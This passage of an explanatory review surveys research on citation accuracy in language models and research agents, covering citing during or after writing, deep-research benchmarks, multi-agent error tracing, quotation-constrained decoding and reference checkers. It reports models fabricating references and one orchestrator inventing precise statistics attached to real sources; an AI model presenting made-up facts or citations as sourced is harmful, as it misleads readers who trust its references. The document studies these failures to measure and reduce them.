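A system can add citations as it writes or attach them to a finished draft. Gao and colleagues tested the second approach by having ChatGPT answer from memory and then citing, for each sentence, the closest match among 100 retrieved passages. On ambiguous factual questions, these answers were nearly as correct as those written from five retrieved passages, but their citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6%. On questions that needed longer explanations, the answers from memory were more correct, but their citation recall was 15.5%, compared with 51.1%. ChatGPT often wrote a true sentence that didn't resemble any retrieved passage closely enough for the program to find support.

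For most high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues nevertheless recommend adding citations after the answer is written. They compared eight methods, nearly all using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. On ALCE's questions, the most advanced method for citing afterwards included 75% of the expected sources, while the most advanced method for citing during writing included 37%. On a fact-verification dataset, citing during writing was more accurate (94% against 77% on a score that combines precision and recall) but included only 27% of the expected sources, compared with 74% for citing afterwards.

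The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The method that did well for Saxena and colleagues retrieves evidence and verifies each citation, whereas the one in ALCE attached the nearest passage without verifying it. Whether citations are verified probably matters more than when they are added.

The newer comparison is also open to doubt. Its simplest version of citing afterwards, which did no retrieval, scored 88% on ALCE's questions, and adding retrieval lowered the score to 34%. These scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that retrieval is the main driver of citation quality. The prompt for the simplest version also asks for the answer and its citations in a single response, so it hardly counts as citing afterwards.

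*C²-Cite* (2026) describes a third option, which traces a finished answer back to its sources through the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns. This method requires a second stage of computation.

### Fewer missing works, many unsupported claims

Retrieval improved GPT-4o's citations in the OpenScholar experiments. Without retrieval, GPT-4o fabricated 78% to 90% of its references when answering scientific questions, depending on the field. Asai and colleagues also scored citation quality, using the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision, on four sets of questions that need several papers to answer. GPT-4o scored below 1% on all four sets without retrieval, 22% to 36% with ten retrieved passages, and 38% to 52% with the full OpenScholar pipeline. The full pipeline cost about five cents per question, compared with one cent for plain retrieval.

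The scores for citing from memory are a little too low because the researchers used only the abstract of each existing paper as evidence, so a real paper with the relevant finding in its body got no credit. Even when GPT-4o was given real papers and did a round of self-checking, it scored only about half marks.

A vendor's test suggests that newer models still need retrieval for these questions. In *Zero hallucinated citations*, Koellinger and Ugot tested two general models and SciWeave, the product they were promoting, on 100 of them. They report that 59% of the papers GPT-5.2 cited and 62% of those Claude Opus 4.6 cited were fabricated, while none of SciWeave's were. Zero is plausible for a tool that cites only from a database, but nobody without a stake in the product has confirmed the result.

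Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested separately whether references are correct and whether the cited sources support the claims. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model has to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge makes both checks. Reference failures include errors in the bibliographic record as well as fabricated references.

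For the research questions, they report the overall failure rate and the rate of reference failures. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share of claims whose reference was correct but did not support them.

| Model and condition | Reference failed | Reference correct, claim unsupported | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking, web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
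| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Web search removed about four fifths of the reference failures in both models. The share of claims with a correct reference that didn't support them barely changed for GPT-5.2, because many claims that would have had a bad reference now had a real one that didn't support them. That share halved for Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differed partly because Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias, which a model can open, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of which were PDFs that the models couldn't open from a link.

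The judge may have overestimated the share of unsupported claims. It could fetch a source's full text but saw only the 1,500 or so most relevant words, so it would have missed a supporting detail elsewhere in a long paper. On about 120 claims that two people had also labeled, it agreed with them 97.0% of the time about references and 87.9% of the time about support.

Search didn't always help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's overall failure rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer also reappeared later in the conversation, because earlier answers remain part of the model's input.

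### Fourteen models as research agents

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested the longer reports that deep research agents write. They drew 130 queries from two existing benchmarks and gave 14 models the same search tools and instructions. A program split each report into sentences, paired each sentence with the address it cited, and fetched the page. Each pair then went through three tests:

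- **Link works:** the address returns readable content.
- **Relevant content:** a judge model finds that the page is about the same topic as the sentence.
- **Fact check:** a judge model finds that the page supports the specific facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

The table also gives the share of queries for which each model produced a report with usable citations.

| Model | Reports produced | Link works | Relevant | Facts supported |
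|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
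| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. GPT-5.4 had one failure in 2,159 checks. Some of the other failures were real pages behind paywalls or bot detection, so the rate of invented addresses was lower than the failure rate. Among the 11 proprietary models, more than 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but they supported the facts they were cited for only 39% to 77% of the time. A reader who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would often miss this lack of support.

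Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower on facts than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Opus 4.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points higher than Sonnet 4.5. All of these models now have successors, and these mixed results give no reason to assume that the successors improved on this test.

The fact check gives a sentence zero if the page contradicts it, if the page doesn't mention the fact, or if the judge model's verdict is uncertain, so a score of 50% does not necessarily mean that half the claims are false. The paper does not report how often each of these occurred, or name the judge model. According to the paper, people reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions to calibrate it, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with the judge.

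The results also depend on how much of each page the judge saw. The researchers cut every page to its first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, for the relevance test, but they state no limit for the fact check. If the same cut applied, the judge would have marked a figure from page 12 of a report as absent.

The way the program pairs sentences with links could also lower the scores. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Writers often intend this, but an introductory remark or the model's own inference would then fail because the cited source doesn't support it, even though it wasn't based on that source.

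The sample was probably smaller than 130 queries per model. Every figure in the "reports produced" column is a multiple of one thirtieth, and 130 queries could not give 16.7% or 83.3%. If each model was given 30 queries, Pixtral Large's scores come from five reports. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini is too large for a small sample to explain, but the order of the models in the middle of the table means little.

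### More searching and more reading

Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on tool calls (mostly searches and page visits) for two of the models. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, while factual support fell.

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
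| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that a model given more pages mixes up which fact came from which page. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the curve suggests. They don't say how many claims or reports each percentage is based on, and the percentages are consistent with very small counts. GPT-5.4's starting value of 78.6% could be 11 supported claims out of 14, and Opus 4.6's 80.0% could be four out of five. Opus's results at 10 calls exactly match 39 claims, with 36 working links and 29 supported facts. Larger samples could produce the same percentages, but if the counts are this small, some rows may come from one or two reports.

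Most of GPT-5.4's decline came below 10 calls and above 100, with a drop of only 9 points in between. In the main test, where the proprietary models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, it scored 47.7%, higher than in any row of the table with 10 or more calls. Both models declined steadily, so some real effect is likely. Its size is unclear, and so is its cause, since an agent with more searches may also write more specific sentences, which are harder to support.

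Showing a model more of each source seems to make its citations more accurate. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had a model small enough for a laptop write cited briefs on 63 research topics, and varied how much of each source the model saw. The sources supported 45% of its cited claims when it saw 400 characters of each, and 58% when it saw 1,500. Most of the gain came from the first 400 extra characters. The result may not carry over to large models, but a model can hardly report accurately on a paper if it has seen only two or three sentences of it.

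Chaganti also ran the test with the correct papers supplied, defined as those cited in a published, human-written paper on the topic. When the model read 1,500 characters of each source, the support rate was again 58%, so citing the papers an expert would have chosen made no difference to support. When the model searched for papers itself, it cited only about 40% of the correct ones, however much of each source it read. An answer can therefore have well-supported citations and still omit most of the relevant literature, which citation recall as defined in ALCE does not measure.

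### Where citations go wrong inside an agent

A deep research system usually consists of several agents, each a separate run of a language model with its own instructions. One fetches and summarizes pages, another writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator turns the notes into the report. A citation can become separated from its source whenever one agent passes its work to another.

Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in reports that three open-source systems wrote on 20 research questions. The cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For each failed sentence, they compared what the orchestrator wrote with what it had received. If the orchestrator had passed on its input correctly, they checked the agent that supplied the input in the same way, and kept working back until they found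 the error.

They sorted the errors into four types. An agent can write something that its input doesn't support, rely on input that had no citation, drop a citation, or cite only some of the sources it used. AI-Q's orchestrator, for example, paraphrased a remark from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and left out the link in the researcher agent's note. In another report, a researcher agent cited the press release for its statement that a billion-dollar investment by PwC was about 0.5% of the firm's annual fee income. The release gave the investment but not the percentage, which came from other pages that the agent didn't cite.

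The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and 100% in TrajectoryKit's. These shares probably overstate its role, because the tracing starts from the finished report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If a researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled a sentence, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each agent's output directly, AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9% of sentences and its researchers in 70.8%.

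Agents that condensed one document at a time made far fewer errors. The error rate was 3.8% for AI-Q's extracted snippets and 0.9% for MS-Agent's page summaries. AI-Q also receives a summary that combines the top three search results, which had an error rate of 62.0%. Most errors seem to occur when sources are combined. The agents ran on different models, though, and TrajectoryKit, which used one small model throughout, made mistakes in 14.9% of its single-page summaries.

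The type of error also differed between systems. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors in final reports were claims that the agents' input didn't support, often a precise statistic that the orchestrator had made up and attached to a real source. The figure was about 31% in AI-Q and 11% in MS-Agent. Most of the other errors were missing or incomplete citations for claims that a source somewhere in the system did support. These are easier to repair, since the system only needs to restore a link. Some of the unsupported claims still had a basis. One of AI-Q's, for example, contained points that the orchestrator had not received but that appeared in the cited paper, presumably because the model remembered them from training.

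Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs on AI-Q. One replaced the researchers' notes with the raw snippets from the pages those notes cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, each repair raised citation recall by about 5 points, from 64.5% to just under 70%, with no loss in report quality. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so either gain could be due to chance. Citation precision rose more clearly with the raw snippets, from 87.6% to 94.1%. The judge that produced these scores matched human labels on only 76% of 50 test sentences when it had to name the type of error. With either repair, about three in ten of the sentences that needed a source still lacked adequate support.

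## Experiments with answers built from exact quotations

A quotation puts the relevant sentence next to the claim, whereas a source-linked citation leaves the reader to find it in a page or a whole paper. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) timed people checking answers against their sources. The checks took 35 seconds when the citations pointed to short passages and 59 seconds when they pointed to entire documents.

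A model that writes out a quotation can get the words wrong. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind system trained to answer questions with a supporting quotation. After the first stage of training, about 75% of its quotations were exact copies. To deal with the rest, developers can block words that depart from the source, have software do the copying, or delete any quotation that the source doesn't contain.

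### Constrained decoding

Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In constrained decoding, software changes these probabilities while the model is inside a quotation. Any token that would not continue some passage of the source gets a probability of zero, and the software scales up the others so that they again add up to one:

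P′(token) = P(token) ÷ Z if the token continues a passage of the source, and 0 otherwise

Here Z is the total probability that the model had given to the allowed tokens.

Suppose a trial report contains three sentences: "The drug reduced pain", "The drug reduced swelling" and "Mortality did not change". A user asks whether the drug saves lives, and the model has begun a quotation with "The drug reduced". It assigns the next word a probability of 90% for "mortality", 8% for "pain" and 2% for "swelling". The software blocks "mortality" because it never follows "The drug reduced" in the report. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 10%, raises "pain" to 80% and "swelling" to 20%. The model can no longer produce the false quotation, but it will produce a genuine one that doesn't answer the question.

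"Mortality did not change" would have answered the question. Suppose the model gave a 10% chance to starting with "Mortality", 90% to starting with "The", and 100% to every later word except the one after "The drug reduced". Without constraints, the probability would be 10% for "Mortality did not change" and 7.2% for "The drug reduced pain". Constrained decoding leaves the first at 10% but raises the second to 72%, because the software checks only one token ahead and blocks "mortality" only after the model has already generated "The drug reduced".

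*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening in computer code. When completing a line, a model assigned a probability of 57.44% to a function that no longer existed, 19.21% to the correct replacement and 0.20% to an unrelated function whose name starts like the obsolete one. Constrained decoding raised the unrelated function to 57.70% but the correct one only to 20.12%. The paper's remedy is to let the software go back and change earlier tokens.

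Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, instead discard some finished outputs. Their software multiplies the Z values from every step and keeps the output with a probability equal to the product. In the trial example, it would discard "The drug reduced pain" nine times out of ten and always keep "Mortality did not change". This restores the model's original preference but requires repeated sampling. They also proved that, in the worst case, the distortion can become very large when a model puts most of its probability on forbidden outputs, though many models and tasks will be less affected.

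Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) reported a more favorable result in *Constrained Decoding*. They proved that blocking tokens cannot make the correct answer less likely, as long as the constraint permits that answer. In tests of open-weight models on reasoning problems, constrained decoding matched or beat ordinary decoding when the prompt and output format were the same. This is compatible with the code example, where the probability of the correct function rose a little and that of a wrong one rose far more.

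None of these three studies tested quotations, and the condition in the proof often fails for quotations. If nothing in the source answers the question, no permitted quotation is correct, and a model that has opened a quotation mark will probably copy something irrelevant.

### Pointers

Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers who build on the Claude models, has the model point to passages instead of typing out quotations. The feature splits each supplied document into sentences, and Claude marks which sentences support each part of its answer. Software then turns the marks into character positions or page numbers and copies the text from the document. Developers who want larger or smaller units can divide the documents themselves.

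Anthropic guarantees that every citation its citation feature produces points to a real place in the supplied documents, but not that every statement has a citation. In its documentation, the company warns developers who extract data to check each value for a citation, because a prompt that demands only structured data may produce few or none. The feature also can't cite scanned pages without extractable text.

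The published evidence on how well this works is limited. In its launch announcement, Anthropic quotes the chief executive of Endex, a customer that builds software for financial firms, who reported that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. This testimonial combines two kinds of error and doesn't cover citations that point to the wrong sentence.

### Quote, then match

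The third mechanism lets the model write without restrictions and then searches the source for each quotation. Slobodkin and colleagues had Google's Gemini list relevant passages in one version of their system, and their software dropped any it couldn't find in the documents. This method doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, so it works with any commercial model.

Checking quotations against the source text catches real alterations. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), a study of criminal-court opinions, describes models that occasionally changed the text they were extracting, particularly special characters and uncommon legal terms.

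Exact matching also rejects faithful quotations. A PDF may split "treatment" across two lines as "treat-" and "ment", so a quotation containing the whole word won't match. A double space, or a line break where the model typed a space, causes the same failure. A quotation shortened with an ellipsis always fails, because the words on either side of the ellipsis aren't adjacent in the source.

Software can allow for this by ignoring differences in spacing, rejoining split words and searching separately for the text on each side of an ellipsis. Some of these allowances weaken the guarantee. If the source reads "The drug did not reduce mortality", the quotation "The drug did … reduce mortality" passes. Approximate matching has a similar problem. Deleting "not" and the space after it changes only four characters, so in a sentence of 100 characters, a rule that accepts 95% similarity would accept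 a quotation with the opposite meaning.

### Choosing the right passage

A model can copy every word correctly and still start or stop in the wrong place. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a requested passage in a long text and reproduce it exactly. The table gives the share of outputs that matched the passage in full, averaged over three small open-weight models. Their method, CopyGen, proposes a continuation from the source, checks it token by token against the model's predictions with a learned correction, and keeps the part that passes.

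| Method | Contracts | Scientific papers | Code | Random strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 13.7% | 62.3% | 76.9% | 54.5% | 51.9% |
| Constrained decoding | 0% | 62.5% | 89.4% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| CopyGen | 23.6% | 86.4% | 82.7% | 88.4% | 70.3% |

These figures understate how often the quoted words were correct, since an exact copy that ended one sentence early counts as a failure. In one example, a model was asked for a full laboratory procedure but stopped after the procedure's first sentence.

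On scientific papers, forcing the model to follow the source barely helped (62.3% to 62.5%), which suggests that most of the failures there came from choosing the wrong boundaries. The zero on contracts has a technical cause. The models had to put the clauses into JSON, a data format that writes line breaks and quotation marks as special codes, which probably don't occur in the source.

Larger models have trouble with this too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched only 56% of the contract passages. Training on the task helped the small models more than any change in decoding, bringing their average to 91.3%. Adding CopyGen raised that to 95.2%.

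*PEER* (2022), an older system, had the same difficulty. It could not quote from cited documents until the researchers told it where to put the quotation and constrained its output. Even then, its quotations matched the expected ones no better than the document's opening lines did. It beat that baseline only after training on artificial examples.

Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a system that answers only with passages copied from more than 114,000 computational linguistics papers. They tested how well different models select the words to copy, using 100 pairs of a question and a retrieved passage. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of the model's selected words that human annotators had also selected with the share of the annotators' words that the model selected. A small model trained for the task scored 53.6 out of 100, and the best general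 language model scored 48.7.

A score near 50 may understate how many answers were right. For example, the annotators chose a single 92-character sentence from one 4,700-character passage, and a model that picked a neighboring sentence making the same point would have got no credit. The gap between the two models is also uncertain because there were only 20 different questions. The quotations are exact copies only of the converted text, from which the software had removed figures and some formulas.

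### The sentences around the quotation

Most systems surround quotations with the model's own sentences, which none of the three mechanisms restricts. In sample output from Anthropic's feature, posted by the programmer Simon Willison, one of Claude's sentences begins "The GPT-4 barrier was completely broken". In the attached passage, the writer is relieved that things have "changed completely". The software guarantees that the quotation is exact, but the reader has to judge whether Claude's sentence summarizes it fairly.

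GopherCite writes its answer first and then a quotation to support it. Menick and colleagues asked human raters whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to establish it. The raters said yes to both for 80% of answers to 115 short factual questions and 67% of answers to 121 questions that needed an explanation. On the factual questions, reference answers with human-selected evidence scored 83.5%. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions on which it was least confident, its scores rose to over 90% on the factual questions and over 80% on the others.

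These results required more than exact copying. For the short questions, the system wrote 64 candidate answers and kept the one a second model rated highest. Its first attempt passed only 50.4% of the time. Before any training, the base model with constrained quotations passed on 20.7% of the longer questions. When software picked the source sentences most similar to the model's answer, 42.1% passed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the software's excerpts were at least three sentences long and the researchers chose among eight attempts, but it gives no reason to think that constraining quotations improves the choice of evidence.

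Slobodkin and colleagues built a system that first selects passages and groups them, then writes each sentence from one group. They compared it with a version of Gemini that cites whole documents as it writes.

- When answering questions, human raters judged 94.4% of the sentences fully supported, compared with 87.6% for citing whole documents. Helpfulness dropped slightly, from 4.7 to 4.5 out of 5.
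- When summarizing several news articles, the result went the other way, with 79.9% supported against 89.3%.

The new system scored 4.9 out of 5 for fluency on both tasks, at least as high as the alternative. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences were partly supported, and the missing detail was often in the same source sentence as the selected passage or in the next sentence. The model had evidently used text beyond the selected passage. Raters agreed with one another only moderately, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

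A system like ACL-Verbatim avoids the problem by writing no sentences of its own, but this also prevents it from drawing a conclusion that no single author has written down. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". A list of presidents and their occupations would easily establish this, but no short quotation would support it.

### Quoting from memory

In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) tried to get a model to quote without giving it any source. Their method, Quote-Tuning, sampled several answers to each question, ranked them by the share of their 25-character strings that also occur in Wikipedia, and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this share rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on factual questions and from 25.7% to 59.2% when continuing Wikipedia passages. Fluency improved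 on an automatic measure, and scores on four general benchmarks fell by less than two points each.

The experiments did not measure whether the copied strings supported the answers. Twenty-five characters is four or five words, so a model can join several genuine fragments into a false sentence and still score well. The lookup also shows only that a string occurs somewhere in Wikipedia, not in which article, so the reader gets no reference to check. The method therefore does very little to remedy fabricated references, though it may make answers more accurate. On one test, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%.

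### Quotation out of context

Strict versions of all three mechanisms guarantee that the quoted words occur in the source, as the software reads it. They do not guarantee that the words mean the same thing there. Take a source that reads:

> The drug reduced deaths in the first month, but after a year the two groups had the same number of deaths.

Suppose a model generates the claim that a drug saves lives in the long run and supports it with the quotation "The drug reduced deaths", taken from a sentence that qualifies this finding after the word "month". Constrained decoding permits the quotation because each word continues the source and the model can end the quotation at any point. String matching would find the phrase, and a pointer to characters would copy it faithfully. A pointer to whole sentences would work better here because the reader would also see the qualification. But if the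 source had a full stop after "month", the sentence pointer would cut off the qualification too.

Some data from Slobodkin and colleagues suggest that short excerpts lose needed information. One trained version of their system selected parts of sentences, and an automatic judge found 48.9% of its summary sentences supported by the selected fragments. When the researchers gave the judge the full sentences containing those fragments, the figure rose to 83.9%. Part of the increase may come from the judge's difficulty with ungrammatical fragments. Showing the whole sentence, and preferably the ones on either side, takes the reader a few more seconds and would expose many misleadingly cut quotations.

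GopherCite's training could not teach it to avoid such cuts, because the second model that scored its answers received the quotation without the rest of the document. Menick and colleagues wanted to base the scores on the same evidence a human user would see. An excerpt that looked convincing because it omitted the qualification would have earned a high score. The 80% figure likewise measures whether the quotation, as displayed, supported the answer, and some of those quotations may have read differently in context.

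### Faulty sources

An accurate quotation can also come from a source that is wrong or not meant literally. Menick and colleagues ran GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Few web pages say that the drink doesn't make people grow wings, so a system that must quote something has few other passages to choose from.

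An exact quotation can also contain a fabricated reference. The NeurIPS paper that cites the nonexistent "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" is real, and a search can retrieve it. A model could quote the sentence containing that citation word for word, give the correct page, and still pass the fabricated reference on to a new reader.

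## Tests of reference checkers on labelled bibliographies

Researchers test a reference checker by running it on references that people have already labelled as good or bad. The better tools catch most of the bad references, but some also flag about half of the good ones.

### One reference, step by step

Sixteen of the conference papers that Xu and colleagues audited cite a 2020 paper as "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". Its real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". The mistake may come from OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, where the "cite" button returns the wrong title. Their checker, CiteVerifier, processes a reference like this in five steps:

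1. GROBID, a program for reading scholarly PDFs, finds the bibliography and extracts the entry as text. Hyphens from line breaks and misread characters can get in at this point.
2. GROBID splits the text into fields, which here are the authors ("Hendrycks et al."), the title, the conference and the year.
3. CiteVerifier looks for the title in its record of earlier searches, then in a local copy of the computer science database DBLP, then in Google Scholar, and finally on the open web. If it finds nothing, a language model parses the entry again, in case a parsing error spoiled the search.
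4. It compares the cited title with each title it found and keeps the highest similarity score.
5. It accepts the reference if the score is above 0.9 and flags it otherwise.

The similarity score uses edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single characters that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, gives the usual formula, in which |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two titles:

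similarity(a, b) = 1 − lev(a, b) ÷ max(|a|, |b|)

Correcting the AugMix title takes 33 character edits, ignoring capitals and punctuation: 16 to insert "data processing" with a space, and 17 to delete "under data shift" with a space. The longer title has 77 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 33/77, or 0.57, and CiteVerifier flags the reference. The flag would look the same if the paper did not exist, so a person has to find out that this is a record error.

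Xu and colleagues justified the 0.9 threshold by comparing references in published papers with references that models had generated. Only 0.4% of the references in published papers scored 0.9 or lower, mostly because of typing and scanning errors, compared with 50.3% of the generated references. The 50.3% figure isn't the checker's recall, because the threshold determined which generated references counted as invalid.

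A hand check gives a better idea of recall. The researchers examined 400 generated references that CiteVerifier had passed, and all were valid. About half of the generated references were bad, so if CiteVerifier had missed many of them, some would almost certainly have appeared in that sample. This implies a recall of roughly 99% or more for titles that don't exist. But CiteVerifier compares only titles, so it passes a reference with a real title and four invented authors.

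The 0.4% is a substantial burden in published papers, where it would come to about 8,800 of the 2.2 million references. After Xu and colleagues filtered out extraction errors, 2,530 flags remained. Of these, 1,301 turned out to be valid references, 490 pointed to websites, blogs and other non-academic sources, 136 were record errors, and 603 were untraceable.

### Comparing authors as well as titles

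Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a free online checker that also compares authors and journals. It searches Semantic Scholar for the closest papers and scores each field from 0 to 100. It then combines the scores:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

The tool rates a reference as verified if it scores 80 points or more, partial if it scores 60 to 79, and likely hallucinated if it scores below 60. The researchers tested it on 100 bad references that the detection company GPTZero had found in accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers and checked by hand. The tool rated 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified. Its recall was 94% if a partial rating counts as a flag, and 66% if it doesn't.

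Mismatched authors were a far more common sign of a bad reference than mismatched titles. The partial group had an average title score of 93.6 but an average author score of only 8.1. The tool's weights make poor use of this difference, since a reference with a perfect title but no correct author or journal still scores 60. Another flaw is that the tool substitutes the title score when it can't extract any authors, so a reference with a real title and unreadable authors can score 100. Two of the six misses had no author score, and all six had title scores above 92.

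A test containing only bad references can't measure false alarms. Neralla and colleagues point out that a tool that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. The recall figure is probably too high as well, because GPTZero's own software had already flagged all 100 references, so the test left out any that looked genuine enough to fool an automatic checker.

Abbonato's tool, CheckIfExist, gives more weight to authors. When the title matches well but the authors don't, it subtracts half of the points missing from the author score, so a perfect title with no correct author gets 50 instead of 100. When a match is weak or has a discrepancy, the tool also compares author lists from Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, an open index that combines several sources. The published algorithm treats an author as suspect unless all three databases list that person. If one database lacks a real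 paper, all of that paper's authors could become suspect.

### Five tools on the same references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 good and 33 problematic. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
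|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% (32 of 33) | 51% (36 of 71) | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% (31 of 33) | 48% (34 of 71) | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% (29 of 33) | 39% (28 of 71) | 51% |
| HalRef | 73% (24 of 33) | 75% (53 of 71) | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% (18 of 33) | 28% (20 of 71) | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but it flagged 68 of the 104 references, so following up its flags would save about a third of the work of checking everything by hand. HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones, so its flags were no more useful than picking references at random. It is designed for PDFs in the layout of one family of computational linguistics conferences, and other layouts may have caused many of its errors.

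The sample is too small to rank the tools closely. A single reference changes recall by three percentage points, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document. Badalova and Mayr also counted wrong authors, venues and DOIs as problems, without giving separate results for works that don't exist. A tool could therefore have caught every fabricated reference and still had low recall. These limitations explain the false-alarm rates less easily, as even the lowest was over a quarter.

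### Larger tests

In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) collected 982 references to real physics works, enough to separate fabrication from record errors. They left 356 unchanged and had GPT-4o-mini put small errors into 300 and turn the other 326 into references to invented papers. Their checker retrieves the closest real work to each reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the match from 0 to 10. The checker classes a reference as fabricated if it scores below 1.25, correct if it scores 7.25 or more, and a record error if it scores in between.

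On the 792 references they hadn't used to set the thresholds, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 98.3 out of 100 for fabricated references, 81.7 for record errors and 86.1 for correct references. Checking whether a reference existed was evidently much easier than checking its details. The average of the three scores (macro-F1) was 88.7.

Fabrications in real bibliographies are probably harder to catch than these. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to blend two subfields and include at least one made-up name, which produced titles about things like the "HelioTrace Method". Some of the supposedly correct references may also contain errors. One original printed as an example in the paper is dated 2009, but its preprint identifier dates from October 2001. If the 356 unchanged references include any like this, a checker that noticed the wrong year would have lost points.

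In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 2,889 good and 467 bad references as they appear in real manuscripts. Their pipeline searches the web first, then Google Scholar and publishers' pages if the evidence is insufficient. In *CiteAnchor*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) later reran this pipeline with two other language models and compared it with their own checker. The rates in this table come from the counts in the two papers.

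| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit with Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 5.2% | 74.9% |
| CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.3% | 4.2% | 75.1% |
| CiteAudit with OpenResearcher-30B | 47.5% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.9% | 1.9% | 87.5% |
| CiteAnchor with OpenResearcher-30B | 82.2% | 4.4% | 75.0% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 47.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, asked directly | 75.2% | 14.3% | 46.0% |
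| Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked directly | 74.7% | 26.2% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 78.4% | 47.7% | 21.0% |

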